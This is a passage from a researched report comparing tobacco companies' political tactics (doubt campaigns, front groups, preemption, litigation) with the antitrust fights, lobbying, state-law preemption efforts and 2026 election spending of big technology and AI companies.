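Enforcers told the appeal court in July 2026 that Mehta should not have let Google keep sharing search revenue with Apple and others, MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported. The states argue that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the whole verdict overturned. It is also contesting how the remedy works in practice, saying that enforcers are demanding more than Mehta ordered. The two sides asked the court to hear arguments as early as 9 December, Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported.

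In the advertising case, Google avoided a jury trial by paying the government's damages claim before trial. The government was entitled to a jury because it sought damages for what federal agencies had overpaid for advertising. In 2024 Google sent the Justice Department a cheque for about $2.3 million, enough to cover the claim three times over with interest, and the case went to Judge Leonie Brinkema without a jury. She ruled against Google in April 2025.

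According to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*, Brinkema refused on 2 September 2026 to make Google sell AdX, its ad exchange, calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed". Google had warned that its technology handled 55 million requests a second and had to keep working. Rijo (2026) reported in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* that Google would not have to publish its auction code either. Justice Department lawyers had argued that a company that kept all its tools could manipulate its algorithms in ways too hard to detect. The department still praised Brinkema's order to open up the business, but left room to appeal. Publishers including Gannett and the Daily Mail are suing Google for damages, so Google may yet face a bill like Microsoft's.

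Before its trial in April 2025, Meta offered the FTC $450 million and then about $1 billion to settle, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, but the agency wanted at least $18 billion. Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied President Trump in person. The FTC went to trial anyway and lost in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that it had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly, because Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube. After Brinkema's ruling in the Google advertising case ten months later, the Justice Department and the FTC had failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

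Amazon has been more willing to settle when money could end a case. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly in refunds, after the FTC accused it of tricking customers into subscribing to Prime. But it is still fighting the antitrust lawsuit over its store.

Apple has tested how little it could do to comply with a court order. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered it to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple allowed this but charged a commission of up to 27% on those purchases, which left developers little reason to offer the alternatives. The judge held Apple in contempt in April 2025, and Apple has taken that ruling to the Supreme Court.

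### Europe and political relief

Europe's Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance for the largest platforms, so the European Commission doesn't have to prove an abuse of market power in each case. The Commission can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million over its App Store rules and Meta €200 million over the choice it gave users between paying and accepting personalised advertising. Meta's fine was about 0.1% of its 2024 revenue. Both companies appealed, but Apple also changed its terms for developers, and Meta promised users an option with less personalised advertising from January 2026.

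The companies also asked the US government for help. *The United States*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large corporations, recounts that Meta described its fine as a multi-billion-dollar tariff and that the Trump administration adopted the argument. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Europe would have to drop its digital rules if it wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. The CCIA, which had once campaigned against Microsoft's monopoly, now had Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta as members and called the European law a trade tariff.

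Despite this pressure, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over advertising technology in September 2025. The pressure may have made the Commission more cautious about the size of fines, but outsiders can't easily tell whether politics reduced a fine or it was always going to be small.

### Dropped investigations

SOMO cites a 2025 count by the consumer group Public Citizen, which found that the second Trump administration had halted or withdrawn a third of all investigations into alleged misconduct by big technology companies. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. The count includes labour, privacy and consumer protection cases as well as antitrust, and a minor inquiry counts the same as a major lawsuit. The donations don't prove that the companies bought these results, because an administration that wanted less regulation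 would have closed some of the cases anyway.

The largest antitrust cases did not follow this pattern. Trump's first administration sued Google and Facebook, Biden's sued Amazon and Apple and brought a second case against Google, and Trump's second administration kept all five cases going. In March 2025 the Justice Department stopped asking for Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, but it still asked for the sale of Chrome. Judges then refused the break-ups that two administrations had sought.

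A change of administration therefore seems to matter most before a case reaches court, when officials can close an investigation without a judge's approval. In those cases, it may well have helped the companies more than their lawyers did. Once a trial is under way, the government can still weaken its demands, as it did with Microsoft, but the companies' best results since 2025 have come from judges' rulings.

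### Why antitrust has produced no Master Settlement Agreement

The cigarette companies faced the same complaint from the same plaintiffs, and all of them gained from settling it. Technology companies are often on opposite sides, and no single set of terms would suit Microsoft, Apple and Google. Microsoft, the defendant in the 1998 antitrust case, joined Spotify and 32 states in urging the Supreme Court to uphold the ruling against Apple (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*). Microsoft also owns Bing, the search engine that would gain most from stricter limits on Google, while Apple would lose billions of dollars a year if the appeals court banned Google's payments for default placement.

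The MSA also raised every large company's costs by the same amount per pack, which let them raise prices together. An antitrust remedy, by contrast, helps a company's competitors at its expense. If the five platforms negotiated a joint settlement about which markets each could enter and on what terms, they might break the antitrust law it was meant to enforce.

The states that sued the cigarette companies wanted repayment of medical bills, so annual payments met their demand. A government that sues over a monopoly usually wants to change how the company operates, and payments can't substitute for a break-up. Meta's offer of about $1 billion did not meet the FTC's main demand because it would not have put Instagram under a competing owner.

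Technology firms have settled some antitrust cases in which plaintiffs wanted money. In 2023, Google agreed to pay $700 million to consumers and the states over its Play app store and to change some of its billing rules. Attorneys general from every state took part, which makes this the closest an antitrust case has come to the tobacco settlements. But the settlement covered only Google, and the payment did not depend on other companies' actions.

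A state also has less reason to accept a weak antitrust deal than it had to accept the tobacco Master Settlement Agreement. If North Carolina had stayed out of that agreement, it would have lost its share of the money, and its smokers would still have paid the higher cigarette prices. The nine states that rejected Microsoft's settlement gave up no such income, and their residents still benefited from its limits on Microsoft.

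## How did tobacco companies shape politics, and which methods worked?

Cigarette companies had spent four decades trying to sway scientists, city councils, state legislatures, Congress and foreign governments by the time Microsoft began to lobby in earnest. Their corporate political activity, meaning everything they did to influence public policy, is unusually easy to study because lawsuits opened their files in the 1990s. Researchers can now compare what a company told legislators with what its executives wrote to one another.

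### Keeping the science in doubt

On 4 January 1954, the cigarette companies published the "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers. They declared that they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and promised to pay for research into smoking, which their new Tobacco Industry Research Committee would manage. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* traces part of the committee's expertise to the sugar industry. Sugar companies had set up a foundation in 1943 to fund research that supported their position, and the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett.

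The committee only had to keep people uncertain about whether cigarettes were safe, so that legislators could wait for more research and smokers could put off quitting. Much of the work it funded was respectable research on how cancer develops. The companies could cite this research even though it did not test whether cigarettes caused cancer.

The companies also joined the government's own research planning. In 1968 the National Cancer Institute created a Tobacco Working Group to help develop a less harmful cigarette, and invited company scientists because they knew the product. The companies used their seats to follow the government's work and to obstruct its tests of cigarettes on animals, a federal judge later found, as Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) recount in *Compromise or Capitulation?*

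Tobacco companies had a legal reason to deny that nicotine was addictive. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes a memo in which the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying group, warned that companies could not defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. Philip Morris denied addiction until October 1997, when it conceded to a Senate committee that cigarettes were addictive "under some definitions".

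The campaign of doubt did not prevent the Surgeon General's 1964 report or the long decline in smoking that followed. It did help the companies in court, but their delaying tactics and the warnings on packs probably helped more. Once the files were public, the research programme became evidence of fraud.

The Justice Department sued the companies in 1999 under a racketeering law that was written for organised crime but also covers other groups that commit repeated frauds. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in 2006, in a 1,682-page opinion that identified 145 acts of racketeering, according to Rotman, Ballweg and Gray (2022) in *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts*. An appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2009, finding that the companies had known their statements were false. But the courts had already ruled out taking the companies' past profits,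 so the main penalties were a ban on terms such as "light" and an order to publish corrections. Appeals delayed the first corrections until November 2017, almost 64 years after the Frank Statement.

### Speaking through allies

*The Policy Dystopia Model* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016) quotes a 1989 Philip Morris paper on second-hand smoke that advised the company to speak sometimes as itself, sometimes as independent scientists and businessmen, and finally "as the smoker". Legislators who distrusted a cigarette company might still listen to a restaurant owner. Some of the industry's allies were front groups, organisations that look independent but that an industry funds or directs. Others already existed and accepted the companies' money.

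Restaurants were the most useful allies against smoking bans. After Beverly Hills banned smoking in restaurants in 1987, the Beverly Hills Restaurant Association complained that business had fallen by 30%. A public relations firm had created the association for the tobacco industry. The city weakened its ban, and sales tax records later showed that the restaurants had lost no business.

A restaurant association that took tobacco money made the same claim ten years later in Marquette, Michigan. It predicted a 20% fall in sales and cited the experience of Mesa, Arizona. *Tobacco industry litigation to deter local public health ordinances*, by Nixon, Mahmoud and Glantz, reports that restaurant sales in Mesa had risen.

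Smokers were harder to organise. The public relations firm Burson-Marsteller created the National Smokers Alliance for Philip Morris in 1993. In 1997, when Winthrop, Massachusetts, considered ending tobacco sales, Philip Morris telephoned smokers to find people who were "articulate" and "strongly opposed", according to *Tobacco industry and public health responses to state and local efforts*. At least 200 people attended the hearing, and most opposed the plan. Their opinions were presumably sincere, but the town could not tell how many would have come without the calls.

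The Tobacco Institute set up a committee in 1983 to work with trade unions, which could oppose cigarette taxes as unfair to low-paid workers. Companies in Southeast Asia allied with tobacco farmers. *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia* reports that lobbyists kept Indonesia out of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. In 2009 they opposed a clause in an Indonesian health bill that called tobacco addictive. Parliament passed the bill with the clause, but the clause disappeared before the president signed the bill. Lobbying failed to keep most other countries out of the treaty, which 180 had joined by 2016.

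Philip Morris defended its work with restaurants in a statement published by the newspaper Dawn. It called a total smoking ban in restaurants and bars extreme and saw nothing wrong with seeking support from businesses that might agree. This is a fair defence of an open alliance, because restaurant owners did fear losing customers and other industries also recruit allies. But it doesn't excuse inventing an association or hiding who paid for one.

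Openness could also defeat these alliances. In 1993 the Los Angeles Hospitality Coalition, which got 98% of its $211,144 in funding from tobacco companies, tried to force a referendum on the city's smoke-free restaurant law. The city clerk rejected some of the petition signatures because the people who collected them were not Los Angeles voters, and an appeals court upheld the decision.

By the late 2000s, when the European Union was considering smoke-free policy, other businesses were wary of being linked to tobacco companies. *Unpacking commercial sector opposition to European smoke-free policy* found a "fear of association" with tobacco and no unified industry campaign. Tobacco-related organisations made 35 submissions, against 81 from health organisations. The tobacco companies' reputation may not fully explain the lack of a unified campaign, because the EU's eventual recommendation was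 not binding and companies had less reason to oppose it.

The method is still in use. *New image, same tactics* describes how an Australian retailers' association signed a A$250,000 contract in 2020 with a public relations firm that also worked for Philip Morris International. The firm was to lobby for legal sales of nicotine e-cigarettes in shops. In 2024 Australia instead restricted the sale of all e-cigarettes to pharmacies.

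### Offering a weaker rule

A company that expects to lose can offer a mild rule instead of a strict one. In 1994, British American Tobacco persuaded Uzbekistan to replace a planned tobacco law with a voluntary advertising code. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document, written for a large British-based company, as evidence that the industry knew such codes did little. The codes held off binding rules and gave companies a reason to keep meeting ministers.

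Smoking sections in restaurants served the same purpose on a larger scale. In 1995 Philip Morris began an international "accommodation" programme, which promoted ventilation and separate sections as an alternative to bans. Schneider, Sebrié and Fernández (2011), in *The so-called "Spanish model"*, found that the programme grew from 460 sites in 9 countries to 8,357 sites in 47 countries by 1999, when it cost $15 million. Philip Morris planned and funded it, and an international hotel and restaurant association ran it. Its showcase sites included restaurants used by legislators at the European Parliament.

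Spain's 2006 smoking law closely resembled the programme. Bars and restaurants under 100 square metres could choose whether to allow smoking, and larger ones could have smoking rooms. At least eight other European countries and five in Latin America adopted partial bans between 2006 and 2011. In Germany, lobbyists for the tobacco and hospitality industries cited Spain's law as an example that was fair to everyone.

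It is uncertain how much of this Philip Morris caused. Four of the nine European countries, including Germany, had never had the programme, and a government may exempt small bars simply to win their owners' votes. The evidence for the company's influence is strongest in Spain, where Philip Morris hired a public relations agency and commissioned a study predicting a 7% fall in restaurant revenue. Spain's partial ban lasted five years. The success of full bans in Ireland and Britain, along with studies of smoke in Spanish bars, helped persuade the government to remove the exemptions in January 2011.

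### Moving the decision to the state capital

Mowery, Babb and colleagues (2012) explain in *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* that the tobacco industry found local politicians hard to influence and had more success with state legislatures. A few lobbyists can cover one legislature, but a campaign in hundreds of towns needs allies in each. The companies therefore asked the states to preempt local rules. Congress had already barred states and towns from limiting cigarette advertising, a ban it partly lifted in 2009.

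About 1,006 communities had passed tobacco ordinances by the end of 1995. By 1996 the industry had promoted preemptive laws, which bar towns from passing stricter rules of their own, in 29 states (Siegel et al., 1997, *Preemption in tobacco control*). Lobbyists sometimes added a preemption clause to a genuine tobacco control bill, so health groups had to accept the clause or lose the bill. They also used the bills that states were passing to comply with the Synar amendment, a federal law that required states to stop tobacco sales to minors. In many states the result was a weak statewide smoking law with many exemptions.

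The number of states that blocked local tobacco rules depends on which rules researchers count. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that 18 states blocked local rules on smoking, 21 on sales to minors and 17 on marketing. CDC's *Preemptive State Tobacco Control Laws* (1999) dates about three quarters of the state laws blocking local rules on sales to minors to the three years from July 1993.

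Mowery and colleagues found that, at the end of 2001, states with preemption had an average of 35 local smoking ordinances, compared with 81 in other states, but the numbers varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. Smokers in preempted states were significantly less likely to support smoke-free rules, even after the researchers adjusted for taxes, region and spending on tobacco control. Causation may run in both directions, because legislators are also more likely to preempt smoking rules in states where people dislike them.

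Comparisons within a state are more convincing. In *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control*, Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues (2025) counted local smoke-free workplace laws between 1999 and 2021. Illinois towns passed 2 while preemption was in force and 27 after its repeal, and Louisiana went from none to 21. Mowery and colleagues cite a study of an Oregon law that exempted towns with older, stricter rules. Non-smoking bar and restaurant workers in the towns bound by the law had more of a tobacco carcinogen in their bodies than those in exempt towns.

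In 2002, Delaware became the first state to repeal its preemption of local smoking rules. The number of states that preempted those rules fell from 18 to 12 between 2000 and 2010, according to CDC's *State Preemption of Local Tobacco Control Policies*. The number blocking local advertising rules stayed at 18, and the number blocking local rules on sales to minors rose from 21 to 22. Campaigners had put their effort into smoke-free laws, the only one of the three areas where preemption declined.

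A 2020 study by Crosbie and Schmidt, also called *Preemption in Tobacco Control*, found that states had fully repealed 10 of 25 laws preempting local smoking rules, after an average of 11 years. The campaign group Corporate Accountability presented this as a delay of more than ten years in public health protection. The average is at best a rough guide to that delay. It understates how long preemption lasts because it leaves out the laws that states never fully repealed. But preemption did not always delay protection, because some states that blocked local rules also passed strong rules of their own, as California did for workplaces in 1994. The American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation, another campaign group, counts eight preempted states without a full smoke-free law, which together hold 20.8% of the US population.

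Repealing preemption can have quick results. After Colorado ended its preemption in 2019, voters approved at least nine local tobacco taxes, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Better Tobacco Control Policy Starts Locally* (2022). In 2015, nine years after Louisiana repealed its preemption, New Orleans banned smoking in bars and casinos despite opposition from a coalition that included the casino company Harrah's. *Securing Smokefree Laws Covering Casinos and Bars in Louisiana* notes that a wholesalers' group in the coalition had tobacco sponsors.

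Preemption has also spread through laws that many health groups wanted. *Preemption in State Tobacco Minimum Legal Sales Age Laws in the US* found that seven more states introduced or expanded preemption when they updated their minimum age for buying tobacco, bringing the total to 26 by 2022.

### Lawsuits and the threat of lawsuits

Nixon and colleagues examined legal challenges and threats against 28 communities between 1987 and 2003. Courts upheld 14 of the ordinances and overturned nine. Four towns amended or repealed theirs to avoid a lawsuit, and one case was pending. The argument that an ordinance denied smokers or businesses equal treatment under the Constitution never succeeded. The industry did best where a state legislature had explicitly claimed control of the subject, so its lobbying for preemption also helped it in court. The researchers chose cases they thought were representative,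 so the proportions are approximate.

A tobacco company could defeat a local law by funding a lawsuit, even without winning a ruling. Puyallup, Washington, passed a smoke-free restaurant law by four votes to three in August 1994, and R.J. Reynolds paid for a lawsuit by nine restaurant owners. The city attorney had found nothing in state law against the ordinance, but the council feared years of appeals and repealed it in December, before it took effect. Marquette, Michigan, later fought a similar case up to the state's Supreme Court for only $80,000. The city lost, but it kept the rest of its smoking law because the restaurants had challenged only the part that covered them.

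East Brunswick, New Jersey, banned cigarette vending machines in 1990, and the machine companies sued. The town received help that Puyallup had not. Its attorney's private firm defended the ban at a discount, and health groups sent information and legal briefs. The state's Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1994.

The companies won their largest court victory against the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In August 1996 the agency claimed authority over cigarettes, treating nicotine as a drug, and issued rules to limit marketing to children. Philip Morris and four other companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that power. Congress granted it in 2009 and brought back the 1996 marketing rules.

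The 2009 law also required pictures of the effects of smoking to cover half of the front and back of each pack. The FDA proposed nine in 2011, the companies argued that the pictures violated their freedom of speech, and an appeals court struck them down in 2012. The agency issued eleven new pictures in 2020, but further litigation had delayed them by December 2022, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*. The companies have had much more success with free-speech arguments than with equal-treatment arguments.

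Outside the United States, the companies turned to trade and investment treaties. In 1993 they delayed large pack warnings in Canada for 11 months by citing trade agreements. When Canada then considered plain packaging, which removes logos and brand colours, two companies hired the former chief US negotiator of the North American Free Trade Agreement, who told a parliamentary committee that Canada would owe enormous compensation. Canada did not adopt plain packaging until 2019. Ulucanlar and colleagues quote a British American Tobacco document that conceded such arguments were "sometimes not conclusive" but still recommended them for lobbying governments.

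Some investment treaties let a foreign company bring a claim against a government before private arbitrators. Philip Morris used one against Uruguay in 2010, over warnings covering 80% of the pack and a rule allowing only one version of each brand. The arbitrators rejected the claim in 2016 and ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs. After Australia announced plain packaging in April 2010, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Philip Morris acquired the company's Australian business in February 2011 and then sued under Australia's treaty with Hong Kong. In 2015 arbitrators refused to hear the claim because the company had reorganised itself to bring it.

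Neither country withdrew its rules, and Australian packs lost their branding on schedule in December 2012. But the claim against Australia, though it failed, delayed plain packaging in New Zealand, which announced in 2013 that it would wait for the Australian case before enforcing a similar law. Plain packs became compulsory there only in 2018.

### Why Philip Morris asked for regulation

Soon after winning the FDA case in 2000, Philip Morris began to campaign for the agency to regulate cigarettes. It had prepared for this while still fighting in court. McDaniel and Malone's *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* is based on about 3,000 relevant internal documents, most from 2000 and 2001.

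In public, Philip Morris talked about predictable rules and informed adult smokers, messages it had tested on 12 focus groups. But in March 2001 Steve Parrish, a senior vice president, told the board that regulation was part of a plan to make Philip Morris a normal, legitimate company again. A company poll that month found that 50% of adults viewed Philip Morris unfavourably, but only 35% did once they knew that it supported FDA regulation. Executives also thought some regulation was inevitable and expected better terms from the Republican Congress of the time than from a later Democratic one.

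Philip Morris may also have hoped for legal protection. Glantz and colleagues cite a 1998 company paper proposing that adults accept the inherent risks of smoking while the government took responsibility for informing them. This arrangement resembles the protection the companies had gained from warning labels. In another company survey, 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would suggest that cigarettes can be safe, according to UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005).

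Philip Morris cared a great deal about the terms. In 2000 a Senate bill would have repealed the federal preemption that protected cigarette makers from some lawsuits, and the company's chief lobbyist promised to do everything possible to defeat any bill with that provision. A year later the company's public relations firm prepared talking points for the sponsor of a House bill, while Parrish told the *Washington Post* that the company did not back the bill. The table compares what Philip Morris wanted in about 2001 with the law that Congress passed in June 2009.

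| Subject | What Philip Morris wanted | What the 2009 law did |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | No power to remove it entirely | The FDA can reduce it but not to zero |
| Ingredients | No changes that would spoil the taste | The FDA can order changes but must consider feasibility and the risk of a black market |
| Warnings | Text on 25% of the pack | Pictures on half of the front and back |
| Words such as "light" | Keep them | Banned them without FDA approval |
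| State and local advertising limits | Keep federal preemption | Lifted part of it |
| Products sold as less risky | Judge the benefit to individual smokers | Judge the effect on the whole population too |

Philip Morris got the limits on the FDA's power over the product itself and supported the law, even though it lost most of the arguments about what smokers would see and read. Most of the documents predate the law by eight years, so they are better evidence of why the company first sought regulation than of why it accepted the final terms.

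Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the law, which some critics called the Marlboro Monopoly Act. Philip Morris sold about half of American cigarettes, and the law made it harder for its competitors to catch up. New products would need the FDA's approval, while those on sale by 15 February 2007 would not, and smaller companies would have fewer ways to advertise. Reynolds, Lorillard and others challenged the marketing rules in court within months, and Philip Morris did not join them.

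Health groups disagreed about the bill. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and its allies thought compromise was the only way to get the FDA any authority. Glantz and colleagues thought the bill's supporters had settled for terms negotiated in a more hostile political climate, and objected to the tobacco industry's three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee. The companies have since fared better than the text of the law would suggest. The picture warnings stalled in court, and the FDA proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022 but withdrew it in January 2025.

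### The Policy Dystopia Model

Ulucanlar and colleagues built the Policy Dystopia Model from 45 papers on how tobacco companies fought taxes and 20 on how they fought marketing rules, all taken from earlier systematic reviews. They broke each paper into its smallest ideas, labelled each idea an argument or an action, and grouped them.

Tobacco companies use these arguments together to predict a dystopia in which the proposed policy has failed and harmed everyone. They claim that the policy will eliminate jobs, encourage smuggling, break trade law, punish poor smokers or even make cigarettes more attractive to the young, and that its health benefits are unproven. They say little about their own lost profits and present any losses as a loss to the whole economy.

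The model groups the actions under five headings: building coalitions, managing information, taking part directly in policymaking, suing, and helping the illicit trade. Each can make an argument more believable. Reynolds, for example, created both an anti-smuggling front group and a company that kept its smuggling networks in Canada running. The industry then used the smuggling problem to get a tax increase reversed.

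Much of the evidence behind the model comes from the companies' own documents, so it shows what they intended better than how common each method was. The model is based on counts of papers that report each method, so it misses methods that left no documents or that no scholar studied. Many of the events are old, and most of the papers concern rich countries, though Ulucanlar and colleagues say their other research found similar methods in poorer ones.

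Business scholars and health researchers had both made earlier lists of these methods. Amy Hillman and Michael Hitt proposed in 1999 that companies influence policy by providing information and money and by mobilising voters, in an exchange that can benefit both sides. A 2014 review of tobacco marketing policy added three more strategies, and the 2016 model rejected the idea of a fair exchange. *Corporate Political Activity* (Ulucanlar, Lauber and colleagues, 2023) combined 11 original frameworks published since 2003 into one for tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and gambling. The 2016 model's dystopia did not fit every case. When governments considered road safety policy, alcohol companies supported education campaigns that would barely affect sales. Philip Morris's pursuit of FDA regulation also fits the dystopia badly, because the company promised that regulation would make things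 better.

### How much time the methods bought

None of these frameworks measures success. The delays below give a rough comparison, but some of the rules might have been late anyway.

| Method | Case | Delay | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-law threat | Canada's large warnings | 11 months | The government went ahead |
| Weaker substitute | Spain's partial smoking ban | 5 years | A full ban |
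| Investment claim against a neighbour | New Zealand's plain packs | About 5 years | Australia won |
| State preemption | The ten fully repealed smoke-free preemption laws | 11 years on average | Repeal |
| Lawsuit over the FDA's powers | The 1996 marketing rules | About 13 years | An act of Congress |
| Free-speech lawsuits | Picture warnings required in 2009 | More than 13 years by December 2022 | Still postponed then |

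The longest delays came from changes in who had the power to make a rule, or from court rulings about the limits of that power. These delays did not depend on anyone believing the companies, and the release of their internal documents did not reverse them. Front groups and efforts to cast doubt on the science relied on concealment, and became a liability once the documents were public.

The companies could also lose before their internal documents became public. Congress banned smoking on flights of up to two hours in 1988 and up to six hours in 1989, over strong industry opposition. Health groups were united, and flight attendants could describe what it was like to work in the smoke. The companies also could not move the decision to a higher legislature than Congress.

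## Do technology and AI companies use the same political methods?

Technology companies have tried to move decisions about privacy and AI to friendlier legislatures, the method that gave cigarette companies some of their longest delays in regulation. They also lobby, fund university research, support sympathetic groups and spend heavily on elections. Most organised groups do some of these things, so concealment is a better test of whether technology companies are acting as the tobacco industry did.

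### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

The $50 million that Jones and Sunderland cite for big technology firms' lobbying of Congress covers only the third quarter of 2025. Meta alone spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, an amount it earned in revenue roughly every 80 minutes. AI companies started lobbying later. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024.

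By 2025 the digital industry was spending about €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, a third more than two years earlier, according to the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. They counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament. The figures come from the companies' own entries in a public register and cover hundreds of firms and associations, so the five platforms account for only part of the total.

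News organisations led by Agência Pública in Brazil and CLIP, a Latin American centre for investigative journalism, compiled a database of 2,977 lobbying actions by technology companies from 2019 to 2025. Reporters can only count what governments disclose or sources reveal, so a country that publishes its ministers' diaries will look more heavily lobbied than one that doesn't. Without a matching count for banks or drug companies, readers also can't tell from this number whether technology firms lobby unusually hard.

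Evidence that lobbying changed a particular rule is rarer. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, point to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies took part in the drafting, and the drafts grew weaker until protections for human rights were optional. The result looks like the mild codes that cigarette companies offered in place of laws. But the code was voluntary, so the European Commission needed terms that companies would sign and might have softened the text without much pressure.

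### Moving decisions to a friendlier legislature

Technology companies first shaped privacy law in the states. Reuters reported in 2021 that Amazon had drafted the general privacy law Virginia passed that year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so residents can't sue a company that breaks it. Other states used it as a model. In 2025 the privacy group EPIC and the consumer group U.S. PIRG graded 19 state privacy laws, failing eight and giving none an A. The grades reflect the two groups' own preferences, and Virginians had no general privacy law before. Still, a company that writes a mild law for one state and promotes it in others is offering a weaker rule to head off a stricter one, as cigarette companies did.

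On AI, the companies have mostly asked Washington to override the states. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that developers who voluntarily cooperated with the federal government should get relief from state rules. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. By November, Republican lawmakers were looking for another bill to which they could add similar language, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

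President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, president of the privacy group EPIC, pointed out within days that a president can't repeal a state law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the agency had no such power.

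In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based on notices. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the act, but no court had ruled. EPIC objected that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements. Puyallup, Washington, similarly gave up its smoking law under the threat of years in court. The lawsuits may not have been decisive in Colorado, though, because legislators had voted to delay the original act in 2025, before anyone sued.

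Congress has not yet passed a law overriding state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, enforce general laws and regulate companies that use AI. As of mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

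The main dispute now is over what kind of preemption a federal AI law would contain. Cigarette companies wanted preemption that set a ceiling on local rules. On 19 November Trahan, whose Democratic Party takes control of the House in January, called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. A floor would give AI companies little of what they want, because they would still have to comply with the strictest state's law.

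AI companies have a better case for national rules than cigarette makers had. A restaurant can easily follow a town's smoking law, whereas a developer usually releases the same model everywhere. That supports a single standard but doesn't settle how strict it should be. The FRONTIER Act at least includes audits and incident reports. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws without putting any federal safety rules in their place.

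### Spending on elections

The AI industry's most visible political method is the super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Cryptocurrency companies provided the model in 2024 by building up a large fund, attacking candidates who wanted strict rules and supporting friendly ones in both parties. Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation and national AI rules that override state laws, adopted the same approach in August 2025. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

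AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The two main networks put $50.7 million into the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

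Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future had replaced one advocate of regulation with another. The contest may still have warned other legislators that writing an AI law could bring millions of dollars of spending against them. Bores told Sledge that the spending had drawn attention to the issue. If so, the warning would be less useful to the industry.

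After the New York primary, the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", lost. Before election day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

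The widest tally makes the AI industry's results look worse than they were. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted 12 competitive races decided by the morning after the vote, and the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of them. The super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But crypto groups spent more than $64 million of the losing money on one Senate race in Ohio. Some of the AI money came from Public First, which wants more regulation and backed the winning side in a Colorado race.

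Companies that wanted Congress to override the states still fared poorly. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) links some of their victories to voters' anger over data centres. Public First also backed losing candidates, so the money may have mattered less than a strong year for Democrats.

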